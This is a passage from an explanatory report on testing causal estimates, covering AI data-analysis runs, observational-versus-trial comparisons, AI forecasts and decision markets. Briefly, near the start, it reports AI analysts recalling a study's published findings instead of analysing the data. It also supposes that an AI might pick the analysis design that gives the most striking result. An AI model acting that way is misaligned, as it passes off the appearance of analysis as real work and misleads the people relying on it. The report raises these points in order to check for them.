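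*Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science* (2026) compared AI analyses of the red card question with the reports of the original 29 teams. It found that 86% of the AI analyses and 76% of the human ones leaned towards yes. The AI conclusions formed two tight clusters, a moderate yes and a weak no, while the human ones were spread more evenly. AI analysts may therefore explore fewer possibilities than the same number of people would. They may also have read about the red card study in training. In some runs of Bertran and colleagues' pilot, the AI recalled the study's published findings instead of analysing the data.

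Other researchers are building tests that separate an AI's choice of design from its calculations. *CausalReasoningBenchmark* (2026) scores the two separately on problems from published research. *CausalVerify* (2026) requires the model to commit to a design before it sees any data. It also substitutes a reference design into the model's work to show whether an error came from the design or a later step. A recipient can likewise ask the AI for a complete target trial protocol before giving it the data, so that it can't choose the design that produces the most striking result.

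### What rerunning the analysis adds

*Same Prompt, Different Outcomes* (2026) found that a model's results can differ between runs even with identical instructions and settings. It recommends doing many runs with models from at least two companies. The extra runs cost little and show how much the answer depends on choices the original analyst may not have mentioned.

The recipient can then sort the runs by the choices they made. Suppose 100 runs give risk ratios from 0.6 to 1.1, and almost all the results below 0.8 come from runs that didn't adjust for income. She should then decide whether the analysis should adjust for income by thinking about what causes what, not by counting runs. She also needs to read some of the code, because a list of choices may leave out some that matter. *ForkSCOPE* (2026) notes that when Bertran and colleagues sorted 1,120 choices into a fixed list of categories,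 about a third didn't fit, and in one example an unlisted choice changed the conclusion.

Reruns can also test a published result. Bertran and colleagues gave AI analysts the written method of one of the human red card teams and let them fill in the details it left out. The AI analysts' estimates clustered around the team's own, so those details didn't matter much.

But when analyses take little effort to rerun, it is also easier to mislead people, because someone can run many analyses and publish only one that supports the claim, along with its working code. As with backtests of many variants, the recipient should ask how many analyses the sender ran. She should also see the exact prompts or do the reruns herself.

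The share of runs that support a claim is not the probability that it is true. If 86% of analyses support the claim, they may all share the same mistake, and more runs won't reveal a factor that isn't in the data. In the example of the 2,000 patients, a thousand careful analyses could all find that the drug halved deaths, even if it did nothing.

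## How causal estimates compared with later randomized trials

Many analyses of the same records can share a mistake that a randomized trial of the same question can expose. Researchers in job training, medicine and advertising have compared many observational estimates with trial results. These comparisons are the closest thing to a backtest for causal estimates. They show the recipient of a new estimate how closely its method has matched trials in the past, even if nobody will ever run a trial of her question.

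### Choosing a measure of agreement

*Emulation of Randomized Clinical Trials With Nonrandomized Database Analyses* (Wang and Schneeweiss, 2023), part of a project called RCT-DUPLICATE, used American insurance records to imitate 32 drug trials. It mostly compared hazard ratios, each of which is the rate of an event, such as a heart attack, in one treatment group divided by the rate in the other. Two of the trials, PLATO and DECLARE-TIMI 58, show how the measure used can affect whether a trial and its imitation are judged to agree. PLATO compared drugs that prevent blood clots, and DECLARE-TIMI 58 tested a diabetes drug. The 95% confidence intervals are in brackets.

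| | PLATO | DECLARE-TIMI 58 |
|---|---|---|
| Trial's hazard ratio | 0.84 (0.77 to 0.92) | 0.83 (0.73 to 0.95) |
| Hazard ratio from insurance records | 0.92 (0.83 to 1.02) | 0.69 (0.59 to 0.81) |
| Same direction? | Yes | Yes |
| Both statistically significant? | No | Yes |
| Records' estimate inside the trial's interval? | Yes, just | No |
| Intervals overlap? | Yes | Yes |
| Standardized difference below 1.96? | Yes (1.31) | Yes (1.76) |
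| Records' estimate divided by the trial's | 1.10 | 0.83 |

The standardized difference is the gap between the logarithms of the two estimates, divided by the standard error of that gap. For PLATO it is

(log 0.84 − log 0.92) / √(0.045² + 0.053²) = −1.31,

where 0.045 and 0.053 are the standard errors of the two studies. Chance alone produces a value beyond ±1.96 only 5% of the time, so both PLATO results could easily be estimates of the same effect. But a regulator who requires statistical significance would accept the drug on the trial's result and reject it on the insurance records. For DECLARE-TIMI 58 she would accept the drug either way, while a doctor would expect it to prevent 31% of events according to the records and 17% according to the trial.

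Small studies agree too easily by some of these measures because their confidence intervals are wide. PRONOUNCE, a trial of prostate cancer drugs, had an interval from 0.59 to 2.79, so any estimate from a 41% reduction in heart problems to a near-tripling would have fallen inside it. The most lenient test is whether the two studies' intervals overlap. If the studies are equally precise, their 95% intervals overlap until the estimates are 3.9 standard errors apart, although a gap of 2.8 is already statistically significant.

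The agreement rate also depends on how agreement is counted. Most of the 32 trials only aimed to show that one drug was not meaningfully worse than another. In ONTARGET, which compared blood pressure drugs, the trial found no difference (1.01), while the records showed a significant 17% reduction (0.83). Wang and Schneeweiss counted this as partial agreement on significance because both results met the trial's aim. The share of pairs that agreed on significance was 75% with partial agreement included and 56% without it. *Assessing the replicability of RCTs in RWE emulations* (2024) applies a different measure to the same project, which also accounts for sample and effect sizes, and gets similar but somewhat more favourable results.

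Summary statistics for many pairs of observational and trial estimates can hide errors. The correlation is still 1 if every observational estimate is exactly twice the matching trial estimate. The average ratio can be 1 even if half the observational estimates are far too high and half are far too low. A recipient should therefore also check how widely the differences vary.

### Job training

In the 1970s the National Supported Work programme offered up to a year of training to Americans with very poor job prospects, randomly assigning applicants to the programme or a control group. The trial found that the programme raised men's 1978 earnings by $886. In 1986 the economist Robert LaLonde replaced the control group with people from national surveys to test whether the statistical methods of the time could reproduce the trial's result. His survey-based estimates varied widely and often showed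 large losses (Imbens and Xu, 2024, *Comparing Experimental and Nonexperimental Methods*). Men in the two main surveys had earned an average of $14,000 and $19,000 in 1975, compared with $3,000 for men in the trial.

In 1999 Dehejia and Wahba reached the opposite conclusion. They used only men whose 1974 earnings were on record. The trial's effect for those men was $1,794. Dehejia and Wahba compared the trainees only with survey members who resembled them, and got estimates close to the trial's.

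Imbens and Xu applied about ten methods, most of them modern, to Dehejia and Wahba's data. With one survey, nearly all the estimates were positive and several were close to the trial's. With the other, they ranged from $4 to $2,420. Imbens and Xu then dropped people who had no close counterpart in the other group. In the second survey, this brought the estimates closer to each other but not to the trial's. They all became losses, while the trial showed a gain of $306 for the remaining men. The margins of error were too wide to establish that the estimates really differed from the trial's.

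They also ran a placebo test on 1975 earnings, which the later training could not have changed. Every method still found a large, significant effect, even with the survey data that had matched the trial's average result. That match may therefore have been luck. Most modern estimates using LaLonde's original sample of men are still negative. The survey comparison that matched the trial's average also gave a wider range of effects for different kinds of men, from −$5,667 to $7,102, compared with −$236 to $3,817 in the trial data.

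Someone who didn't know the trial's result would have seen that several methods agreed but a placebo test failed. They would have had good reason to distrust the estimates because of the failed test, and to give little weight to the agreement.

### Hormone therapy

Doctors acted on one of the best-known mistaken estimates in medicine before a trial had tested it. In the Nurses' Health Study, which has followed American nurses since 1976, women taking hormones after menopause had about 40% less coronary heart disease than women who had never taken them. The Women's Health Initiative then assigned 16,608 women to hormones (oestrogen with progestin) or a placebo. The organisers stopped the trial early, in 2002, because the harms outweighed the benefits. The women on hormones had 24% more heart disease than the women on the placebo, and the excess was largest in the first year.

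In 2008 Hernán and colleagues reanalysed the nurses' data to emulate a target trial. They compared women who began taking hormones with women who did not, and counted follow-up from that point. The hazard ratio was 0.96 (0.78 to 1.18) over the whole follow-up and 1.42 (0.92 to 2.20) in the first two years. The original comparison was based on current users, so it tended to miss women who had a heart attack soon after starting and then stopped. Hernán and colleagues attributed most of the remaining difference from the randomized trial to differences in length of follow-up and time since menopause.

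The reanalysis makes a good case that bad timing caused much of the error. But its authors already knew the trial's result, so it doesn't prove that they would have reached the right conclusion in the 1990s.

### Drug trials and other medical studies

Medical observational studies agree fairly well with trials on average. *Healthcare outcomes assessed with observational study designs* (Toews, Anglemyer and colleagues, 2024) combined the results of 34 reviews for Cochrane, which reviews medical evidence. Ratios in trials averaged 1.08 times those in observational studies (1.01 to 1.15). At that average, a risk ratio of 0.80 in an observational study would correspond to about 0.86 in a trial. The two kinds of study agreed in 23 of the 34 reviews. Toews and colleagues have low confidence in the average, partly because the results varied widely between reviews.

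An average ratio near 1 also doesn't show that any single estimate is accurate. *Comparative effectiveness and safety of pharmaceuticals assessed in observational studies* examines 29 reviews of drug studies and finds a median ratio of 0.92. But 43.2% of the comparisons had differences the paper classes as extreme, and in 17.6% the observational studies and randomized trials differed significantly and estimated effects in opposite directions.

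Some of these studies got different results from the trials because they addressed different questions. In RCT-DUPLICATE, Wang and Schneeweiss tried to rule out this explanation by choosing trials whose patients, drugs and outcomes they could identify in insurance records. They matched patients on more than 100 characteristics and registered each protocol before they compared outcomes. For LEADER, another trial of a diabetes drug, matching moved the hazard ratio from 0.57 in the raw records to 0.82, compared with 0.87 in the trial.

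They then divided the 32 pairs according to how closely the records could reproduce the trial's design.

| Measure | All 32 | 16 close imitations | 16 looser imitations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 0.82 | 0.93 | 0.53 |
| Agreement on significance, full or partial | 75% | 94% | 56% |
| Full agreement on significance | 56% | 75% | 38% |
| Records' estimate inside the trial's interval | 66% | 88% | 50% |
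| Standardized difference below 1.96 | 75% | 88% | 69% |

The worst disagreement was for IMPACT, a trial of lung disease treatments. The trial found a ratio of 0.85 and the records gave 1.13, both statistically significant. Patients had to stop their existing treatment when they joined the trial, which may have made some of them worse for a while, and the records could not reproduce this.

Nobody prescribes placebos in ordinary care, so Wang and Schneeweiss used patients who started a different drug that should not affect the outcome as the comparison group. In three diabetes trials that drug was much cheaper than the new one, so they expected richer patients to be more likely to get the new drug. In all three, the new drug looked better in the records than in the trial (hazard ratios of 0.90 in the records against 1.02 in the trial, 0.89 against 0.98, and 0.81 against 1.00).

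The contrast between close and looser imitations may be exaggerated, because Wang and Schneeweiss drew this distinction after seeing the results. *Concordance between target trial emulation and randomised controlled trials* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) applied the same criteria to 106 pairs of imitations and trials, 29 of them from RCT-DUPLICATE. The correlation between their estimates was 0.83 for the 62 close imitations and 0.58 for all the pairs. In 59% of the pairs, the imitation's estimate was within 20% of the trial's. Agreement has been worse with registry data on cancer patients. When researchers used such data to replicate 141 cancer trials, the hazard ratios agreed in 56% to 70% of the analyses, and no feature of the trials predicted agreement.

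RCT-DUPLICATE also offers a rare test of whether control outcomes can identify bad estimates. The researchers checked 35 control outcomes, on which the drugs were known to have an effect or no effect, and 83% came out as expected. But of the six pairs of trial and imitation whose standardized difference exceeded 1.96, five had passed their control tests, and most of the imitations that failed a control test still agreed well with their trials. On these few cases, the diagnostic ratio of the control tests is about 1. Many of the disagreements probably arose because the trial and the records answered different questions, which control outcomes cannot detect.

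### Advertising

To measure how many extra purchases an advertisement causes, Facebook can run large experiments that randomly decide which users may see it. Facebook also has detailed data on its users. In 2019, Brett Gordon and colleagues used both to study 15 experiments and found that observational methods often failed to reproduce the experimental results. A later study covered 663 experiments, with more than 5,000 pieces of information about each user. It tested matching on the estimated chance of seeing the advertisement, and a newer method called double machine learning. The table gives the median percentage increase in three kinds of outcome.

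| Outcome | Experiment | Double machine learning | Matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early steps, such as viewing a page | 29% | 83% | 173% |
| Middle steps, such as adding to a basket | 18% | 58% | 176% |
| Final steps, such as a purchase | 5% | 24% | 64% |

Even the better method's median estimate for final steps was almost five times the true median. Facebook's software shows advertisements to the people it predicts are most likely to respond, so the people who see them would have bought more anyway. The true effects are also small, so even modest remaining confounding can be much larger than the effects themselves. Insurance records contain much less detail than Facebook's data, but patients who start one of two similar drugs for the same disease are much more alike to begin with. The number of variables in an analysis is therefore a poor guide to its accuracy.

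### Estimates made before the trial reported

Researchers who know a trial's result can, deliberately or not, choose an analysis that agrees with it. Suppose the error in the logarithm of an estimate has a standard deviation of 0.2, and an estimate counts as a match if its logarithm is within 0.1 of the trial's. A single analysis matches 38% of the time. If an analyst tries five versions with independent errors and reports the closest, the reported estimate matches 91% of the time. Shared errors would reduce this advantage but not remove it, as with variants of a forecasting system. Researchers can also decide not to publish an analysis that fails to match.

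Wang, Tang and colleagues reviewed studies that imitated randomized trials. All the imitations came after the trial's publication, and only 35% of the studies had a public protocol or registration. On average, their ratios were 0.97 times those of the trials, a difference that could be due to chance. The same review cites an analysis in which Hemkens and colleagues examined observational studies published before the corresponding trials. Across 16 comparisons, those studies overestimated the treatments' effect on mortality by 31% (3% to 65%). The imitations may have matched the trials more closely partly because the trial results were already known, but the earlier studies were not designed to imitate trials, which could also explain the difference.

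Shirley Wang of RCT-DUPLICATE acknowledges this criticism in Harvard Gazette's *Real world answers for patients running out of time* (2026). To answer it, her team has imitated more than half a dozen trials before their results came out. The first was CAROLINA, which compared the heart risks of two diabetes drugs, linagliptin and glimepiride. The researchers expected to have their results before the trial ended, according to the public registration, Mass General Brigham's *Prediction of Findings From the Ongoing CAROLINA Trial Using Healthcare Database Analyses*. They also required the analysis to pass validity checks before they looked at the main outcome. In one check, the records correctly showed far fewer cases of dangerously low blood sugar with linagliptin.

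| Trial | Predicted hazard ratio | Trial's hazard ratio |
|---|---|---|
| CAROLINA | 0.91 (0.79 to 1.05) | 0.98 (0.84 to 1.14) |
| PRONOUNCE | 1.35 (0.94 to 1.93) | 1.28 (0.59 to 2.79) |

Both predictions agreed with the trials on significance, estimate and standardized difference. Nobody could have adjusted them to fit the results, so they deserve more weight than any two of the other 30 pairs. But they weren't bold, because a guess of 1 for both ratios would also have fallen within both trials' intervals, and would have been closer to CAROLINA's result. Earlier trials of two drugs related to linagliptin had found ratios of 0.98 and 1.00 against a placebo.

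A second team used other American records to predict the results of PRONOUNCE and of a diabetes trial called GRADE. Its main findings agreed with PRONOUNCE's and mostly agreed with GRADE's, even though the records captured fewer than a third of the patient characteristics each trial listed.

The full set of registered predictions would be stronger evidence than these few. RAPS (2019), a society for drug regulation professionals, reported that RCT-DUPLICATE planned to predict seven ongoing trials, but the 2023 results cover only two. Some of the others may not have finished by then. The project has since registered *Prediction of the SURPASS-CVOT Cardiovascular Outcome Trial in Healthcare Claims Data* (Brigham and Women's Hospital). A recipient relying on this track record should look up every registered prediction, including any that the researchers never wrote up. Predictions of effects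 that doctors did not expect would be the most informative.

### AI predictions of experimental results

An AI system can also predict an experiment's result from a description of it, without any data on the participants. In *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments*, Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-4 on 469 effects from 70 American survey experiments. The model simulated how people would answer after seeing each version of the material, and the researchers used the difference between the simulated groups as the predicted effect. In *AI Forecasting*, an earlier version of the work, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues report a correlation of 0.85 between predicted and actual effects, at least as good as human forecasters achieved.

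To check for leakage, the researchers measured GPT-4's accuracy on studies it could not have seen. Many of the 70 came out after its training cutoff, and accuracy remained high for the unpublished ones. The predicted effect sizes were less reliable. Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) note in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* that models overestimate effects in social science experiments. Predictions can be too large even when they correlate highly with the real results, so someone who needs the size of an effect should first compare the model's predictions with known results and scale them down accordingly. Further training may also help. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues trained models on individual answers from 210 past experiments, and the models' predictions improved even for studies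 not in the training data.

Bansal and colleagues tested how well current models could predict the effects of changes to machine learning programs. Three models proposed 288 changes to programs for eight tasks, such as identifying dog breeds from photographs. Half of the changes were meant to improve the program's score and half to worsen it. Five models then predicted the new scores, and the researchers compared the predictions with the actual scores from running the 269 usable changes.

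| Model | Correct direction | Share of variance explained (R²) | Slope of predicted on actual change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 82% | 0.49 | 0.61 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 78% | 0.41 | 0.57 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 76% | 0.38 | 0.56 |
| GLM-5.3 | 72% | 0.18 | 0.25 |
| Kimi K3 | 69% | 0.13 | 0.21 |

Bansal and colleagues conclude that all the models underestimate large changes. When a score changed by two standard deviations, Opus 5.5 had typically predicted a change of about 1.2. The largest changes partly reflect things that no forecaster could foresee, so even a perfectly calibrated forecaster will underestimate them. The shortfall is therefore not a reason to adjust Opus 5.5's predictions upwards.

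To estimate the outcome from the prediction, the recipient needs the slope of actual on predicted change, which equals R² divided by the slope in the table. For Opus 5.5 it is 0.49/0.61 = 0.80, so when the model predicts an improvement of one standard deviation, she should expect about 0.8 standard deviations. For Kimi K3 she should expect about 0.6. In this sense the models overestimate the effects of changes, as they do in social science.

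Accuracy also varied between tasks. Opus 5.5's predictions explained 94% of the variance on a task about toxic comments and 39% on one about dog breeds. GPT-6 Astra once proposed a change meant to make the dog breed program worse. Opus 5.5 predicted that the score would fall by 1.29 standard deviations, but it rose by 1.00.

The models could not have seen the exact results, because the researchers ran the experiments themselves. But the tasks come from old public competitions, and the models may have read discussions of what works on those tasks. Bansal and colleagues report no test of this, so predictions may be worse for an unfamiliar task. They also deliberately mixed good and bad ideas, which made the outcomes more varied. A developer choosing among ideas that all aim to improve a program will probably find them harder to tell apart.

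### Applying the record to a new estimate

Suppose a carefully matched study of insurance records finds a hazard ratio of 0.80, with an interval from 0.72 to 0.89. That interval covers only chance variation in the records. Across RCT-DUPLICATE, the logarithm of the trial's estimate was on average 0.01 higher than the logarithm of the estimate from records, but the 95% range for the difference in a single pair was −0.38 to 0.39. If the same range applies to the new estimate, a trial's hazard ratio could be anywhere from about 0.55 to 1.18.

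She can still be fairly confident about the direction of the effect. If the differences follow a normal distribution, there is an 86% chance that the trial's estimate would also be below 1. That chance would be only 58% if the ratio from the records were 0.95, and over 99% if it were 0.50. Part of the spread comes from random variation in the trials themselves, so the new estimate is probably somewhat closer to the true effect than this range suggests.

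These figures apply to a new question only if it resembles those already compared with trials, and trials do not cover a random sample of causal questions. Companies pay for trials of products they want to sell. Nobody can ethically assign people to smoke or countries to lockdowns at random. Wang and Schneeweiss also selected trials for which insurance records contained the main confounders. Of the 106 pairs in Wang, Tang and colleagues' review, 99 concerned drugs, and the review excluded policies, education and lifestyle changes.

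The observational estimates that are later tested in randomized trials are not a representative sample. Some effects, such as that of smoking on lung cancer, are so large that observational studies settled them without a trial, so these comparisons leave out some of the clearest successes of observational research. Researchers also often launch a trial because an observational estimate looked promising, and the most promising of many estimates is likely to be too high.

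The errors in the drug studies are probably close to the smallest that can be expected for a claim about a city's policy, because two patients who start different drugs for the same disease are usually more alike than a city that adopts a policy and one that doesn't. Nobody has measured how much larger the errors are for policy claims, so the recipient has to use her judgement. If she doubles the spread, the chance that a ratio of 0.80 is in the right direction falls from 86% to 71%.

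## Scoring forecasts that depend on a condition that may never occur

People usually want a forecast about a policy before anyone has adopted it. Suppose a legislature is debating a stimulus package to prevent a recession. Its members could ask an AI system for any of these:

- an ordinary forecast: how likely is a recession next year?
- a conditional forecast: how likely is a recession if the stimulus passes?
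- a causal forecast: how much would passing the stimulus change the chance of a recession?

Statisticians write the ordinary forecast as P(recession) and the conditional forecast as P(recession given stimulus). For the causal forecast, they compare the probability of a recession if somebody makes the stimulus pass, regardless of other circumstances, with the probability if somebody blocks it. They write the first of these as P(recession given do(stimulus)).

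Legislatures tend to pass stimulus packages when the economy is already in trouble, so a recession can be more likely in futures where a package passes (the conditional answer) even if passing it makes a recession less likely (the causal answer). In this invented example, the health of the banks affects both the vote and the economy. Each cell shows how many of 1,000 possible futures fall into it and what share of those have a recession.

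| | Stimulus passes | No stimulus |
|---|---|---|
| Banks in trouble | 150 futures, 60% with a recession | 50 futures, 80% with a recession |
| Banks healthy | 50 futures, 4% with a recession | 750 futures, 8% with a recession |

The stimulus lowers the risk of recession whether or not the banks are in trouble. But a recession comes in 92 of the 200 futures with a stimulus (46%) and in 100 of the 800 without one (12.5%), because most of the futures with a stimulus have troubled banks. Someone who read these conditional forecasts as causal effects would wrongly conclude that the stimulus nearly quadruples the risk.

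The causal forecast applies each column's risks to all 1,000 futures, of which 20% have troubled banks. If the stimulus always passed, the chance of a recession would be 0.2 × 60% + 0.8 × 4% = 15.2%. If it never passed, the chance would be 0.2 × 80% + 0.8 × 8% = 22.4%. The stimulus therefore cuts the risk by 7.2 percentage points. The ordinary forecast is 19.2%.

Current AI systems give conditional forecasts that can mislead decision-makers. FutureSearch's *Introducing Decision Forecasts* reports asking Claude Opus 5 for the chance of an AI-caused event with over $1 billion in damages. The model gave 62% if the United States legislated a pause in training the most advanced AI before the end of 2026, and 8% if it didn't. Its rationale was that such a law was very unlikely (1.5%) and would probably follow some great shock, which could also cause the damage. This is a sensible conditional forecast,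 but a legislator who read only the numbers might vote against the pause for no good reason.

### Cancelling the forecast when the condition fails

Forecasting platforms and prediction markets usually cancel a conditional question if its condition isn't met. Suppose a trader pays 46 cents for a contract that pays $1 if there is a recession, on condition that the stimulus passes. If the legislature votes the stimulus down, she gets her 46 cents back. As long as her forecast can't influence the vote, this rule rewards honesty, because she gains or loses money only if the stimulus passes, which is the case she was asked about.

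The rule leaves many forecasts untested. A tester who needs 784 scored questions to compare two systems must ask about 3,900 if each condition has a 20% chance of being met, and about 52,000 if the chance is 1.5%, as with the pause. Report 9's projection of deaths if nobody reacted to the virus can never be scored, because people did react.

Forecasts that do get a score are scored as conditional forecasts, even if the recipient wanted causal ones. In the stimulus example, a forecaster who gives the conditional probability, 46%, has the best possible expected Brier score. One who gives the causal figure, 15.2%, has an expected score that is worse by (0.46 − 0.152)² = 0.095. A system trained on such scores would learn to answer 46%. A good record on conditional questions is therefore weak evidence that a system can predict the effects of decisions.

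### When the forecast decides which option is tried

Cancelling forecasts causes a further problem when the decision depends on them. *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, by Chen, Kash and colleagues, gives the example of a manager who will hire whichever of two developers is more likely to finish a project on time. The current forecasts are 60% for developer A and 80% for developer B. The manager pays each new forecaster according to how much she improves on these forecasts, and cancels the forecast for the developer he doesn't hire.

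Suppose a forecaster believes the right figures are 70% for A and 80% for B. If she reports them honestly, the manager hires B, and she earns nothing because she hasn't changed B's forecast. If she instead reports 70% for A and 65% for B, the manager hires A, the developer she believes is worse. She can then expect to be paid for improving A's forecast, and nobody will ever find out that her forecast for B was wrong.

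According to Chen and colleagues, Othman and Sandholm were the first to analyse this problem formally. They studied a decision maker who always takes the option that looks best. With a single forecaster, the decision maker can design payments that lead the forecaster to name the best option honestly. With several forecasters who revise each other's forecasts, no scoring rule makes honest reporting the best strategy in every case.

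Chen and colleagues extended this result to any way of choosing that gives some option no chance of being chosen. The proof compares two forecasters who agree about everything except an option that nobody will try. No outcome can show which forecaster is right, so no score based on outcomes can give both a reason to report honestly on that option. They also proved that a scoring rule can make honesty the best policy if every option has some chance of being chosen. One way is to divide the score for the chosen option by the probability of choosing it. An option with a 5% chance is scored only one time in 20, but its score is multiplied by 1/0.05 = 20, so on average the forecaster's reward no longer depends on which option the manager prefers.

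In the hiring example, suppose the manager hires the developer with the higher forecast 95% of the time and the other 5% of the time. The forecaster's payment is the reduction in the Brier score, divided by the probability of the hire the manager made. The table shows her expected payment.

| Her report | Manager always hires the favourite | Manager hires the other developer 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|
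| Honest: A 70%, B 80% | 0 | 0.010 |
| Dishonest: A 70%, B 65% | 0.010 | −0.0125 |

A forecaster who reports honestly now gains 0.05 × 20 × (0.7 − 0.6)² = 0.010. One who reports dishonestly gains the same for A but loses (0.8 − 0.65)² = 0.0225 for B, whom the manager may still hire.

However, payments become much more variable. If the manager pays $1,000 per point, the honest forecaster gets nothing in the 95% of cases when the manager does not hire A. She gains $1,400 in the 3.5% of cases when the manager hires A and A finishes on time, and loses $2,600 in the 1.5% of cases when A is hired and finishes late. Her average gain is $10. The standard deviation of her payment is about $410, compared with $92 if the manager were certain to hire A. Her expected total gain would take about 6,800 such decisions to reach two standard deviations of that total, compared with about 340 if hiring A were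 certain. As the smallest probability approaches zero, the weight and the manager's maximum possible payment grow without limit.

The manager also has to hire the developer he thinks is worse one time in 20. That may be acceptable for a small project, but few legislatures would accept that risk with a stimulus. Even with this rule, the guarantee covers only forecasters who care about nothing but their average payment. It doesn't cover a friend of developer A, or a trader who misleads others in an early round to profit from their mistakes later.

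Without randomness in the decision, honest mistakes can also go uncorrected. If a system wrongly gives B a 50% chance of finishing on time, the manager hires A and never learns about the error. When decisions follow the system's advice, the record therefore covers only the options it recommended.

### The dispute over decision markets

A decision market helps someone choose among options by using a conditional market for each one. In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, the economist Robin Hanson traces his case for decision markets to a 1999 article. He calls government by such markets futarchy. Under futarchy, for example, a legislature would pass a stimulus bill if traders expected a better economy with it than without it.

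Critics object that these prices can reflect the reasons for a decision as well as its effects. *Prediction Markets are Confounded* argued in 2015 that such confounding could lead a society governed by these markets to a wrong decision. In *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, the blogger Dynomight gives the example of markets on Tesla's share price if its board does or doesn't fire Elon Musk. Traders might think that a new chief executive would do slightly better, but that the board's chair would fire Musk only if she had come to hate him and wanted to ruin him. They would then expect a low share price if she fired him, even though they thought the firing itself would raise it. Asking about a firing next week and a share price in six months doesn't help, because the chair's hatred would come before both.

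Hanson accepts that this can happen and calls it decision selection bias. He argues that it arises only when traders set prices, new information then appears, and somebody uses that information to decide. His remedies are to let people with inside information trade, to announce the moment of decision just beforehand, or to base the decision on the market's prices. These could work in the stimulus example because traders who know that the banks are in trouble will price a recession at 60% with the stimulus and 80% without it, so the comparison is no longer confounded.

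Dynomight replies that letting the market decide isn't enough. Suppose coin A has a 60% chance of landing heads, while coin B has a 59% chance of always landing heads and a 41% chance of always landing tails. The organiser will flip whichever coin has the higher price and pay $1 per contract if it lands heads. Traders in the other coin get their money back. Coin A is more likely to land heads, but traders should pay more for B if they may learn the truth about it before the market closes. They collect $1 if B always lands heads and get a refund if it always lands tails.

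Bolton Bailey tried this with a real market, and traders did bid B well above A. The price was right by the time the market closed, because the organiser revealed the truth about B a day earlier. Dynomight then proposed a version in which the bias lasts until the end. Each day the organiser draws a number from 1 to 30, closes the market on a 1 and reveals the truth about B on a 2. It is equally likely that the closing or the reveal comes first, so a fair price U for coin B satisfies

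U = 0.5 × 0.59 + 0.5 × (0.59 × 1 + 0.41 × U),

which gives 74 cents. If the market closes before the reveal, the organiser flips B, although A was more likely to land heads. This costs only one percentage point here, but B would also have beaten a coin with a 70% chance of heads.

Hanson agrees that the prices in both versions are badly biased, but replies that both contain the sequence he warns against. In the second version, he would open a new market just before each possible closing time, with three options: coin A, coin B, or wait. The two sides therefore agree on how the bias arises, but disagree about how often it matters and how easily a real government could avoid it. In another post, *Decision Selection Bias*, Hanson varies the relationship between a company's value with and without its chief executive, and finds that the bias seldom reverses the advice. But officials nearly always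 know things that outside forecasters don't, and they rarely commit to deciding at a fixed moment. A recipient should therefore assume that conditional forecasts of government decisions are confounded unless she has reason to think otherwise. Dynomight also favours running more of these markets, as long as people treat the prices like the results of observational studies.

### Using chance to get a causal answer

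Random decisions remove the bias, but people then dispute how much is lost by making them. Hanson suggests limiting the loss by having a government randomly reject only 5% of the proposals it would otherwise have adopted. In the stimulus example, this hardly changes the ordinary forecast for "no stimulus", which rises from 12.5% to 13.1%, because nearly all the futures without a stimulus still have healthy banks. As a commenter on his post implied, forecasters need a separate question about random rejections. The correct forecast for that question is 62% (0.75 × 80% + 0.25 × 8%), compared with 46% when the stimulus passes. The 16-point difference is the true effect in situations where the legislature would pass a stimulus. It is larger than the overall effect of 7.2 points because most of those situations involve troubled banks.

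*No, futarchy doesn't have this EDT flaw* proposes randomizing much less often. The organiser cancels all bets 99.9% of the time, and the decision maker can then use the prices to decide. The other 0.1% of the time, she chooses at random and the bets count. Traders are paid only when the choice is random, so they have to predict what a random choice would cause.

Traders also have little reason to do careful research for a one-in-a-thousand chance of being paid. The post proposes multiplying the rewards by 1,000. A $10,000 subsidy for traders becomes $10 million, which the organiser gets back 99.9% of the time, and an insurer could cover the risk for slightly over $10,000. Commenters replied that traders would still have to tie up money that could earn interest elsewhere in bets that almost never count. Someone who wanted to mislead the decision maker would also rarely have to pay for false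 bets, although the rare losses would be large. More fundamentally, the scheme works only if the decision maker agrees to it. As one commenter noted, a person who wants to know what would happen if Apple sued him can't make Apple roll dice to decide whether to sue.

### Asking about each possible background

As an alternative to making decisions at random, *Mantic Monday*, a January 2026 column, suggests asking forecasters to predict what the conditional forecasts will be just before the decision. In the stimulus example, everyone may know by the eve of the vote whether the banks are in trouble. If so, there is a 20% chance that the two conditional forecasts will be 60% and 80%, and an 80% chance that they will be 4% and 8%. The weighted averages are 15.2% and 22.4%, which are the causal figures. The method fails if the legislators know something on the eve of the vote that the forecasters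 don't.

An AI system could do the same calculation directly. Alexander reports that forecasting experts suggested having a system make a separate conditional forecast for every combination of background facts and then combine the forecasts. Ten yes-or-no facts have 1,024 combinations, which is too many for a person but manageable for an AI. At least one company does something like this, but nobody has published a study of how well it works. The method is the forecasting equivalent of adjusting for confounders, so it can also go wrong if the list of facts leaves out an important one.

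FutureSearch uses a simpler method, a prompt that tells the forecaster to imagine advising the decision maker in person just before the decision and to forecast the outcome under each option. The company recommends this only if a specific person is deciding, provides the relevant context, will decide soon and can't easily reverse the decision. A grant application usually meets these conditions, but the pause in AI training doesn't, and FutureSearch says the method did not fix that example. The company judges the method by the reasoning it has seen rather than by comparing predicted effects with measured ones, so the only evidence of accuracy is the forecaster's good record on ordinary questions.

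### Scoring the scenario closest to what happened

Epidemic forecasters often work with scenarios, which are detailed conditions that never come true exactly. The US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub asked several teams to make projections months ahead under the same scenarios. *Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub for informing pandemic response under uncertainty* (Howerton, Contamin and colleagues, 2023) compared each scenario's assumptions with what happened, to separate bad assumptions from bad modelling. The scenarios stayed close to reality for 22 weeks on average, until new variants made them obsolete. While the assumptions held, the combined projections' intervals contained about the share of outcomes they were meant to contain.

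Scoring projections only while their assumptions stay close to reality is better than leaving them unscored, and it shows how long such assumptions may last. But suppose one scenario assumes that many people get vaccinated and another assumes that few do. If many do, researchers can score only the first. The difference between the two remains untested, and an official deciding whether to pay for a vaccination campaign needs that difference. Researchers must also decide what counts as close, and they should do so before they see the scores.

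### Replaying a simulated world

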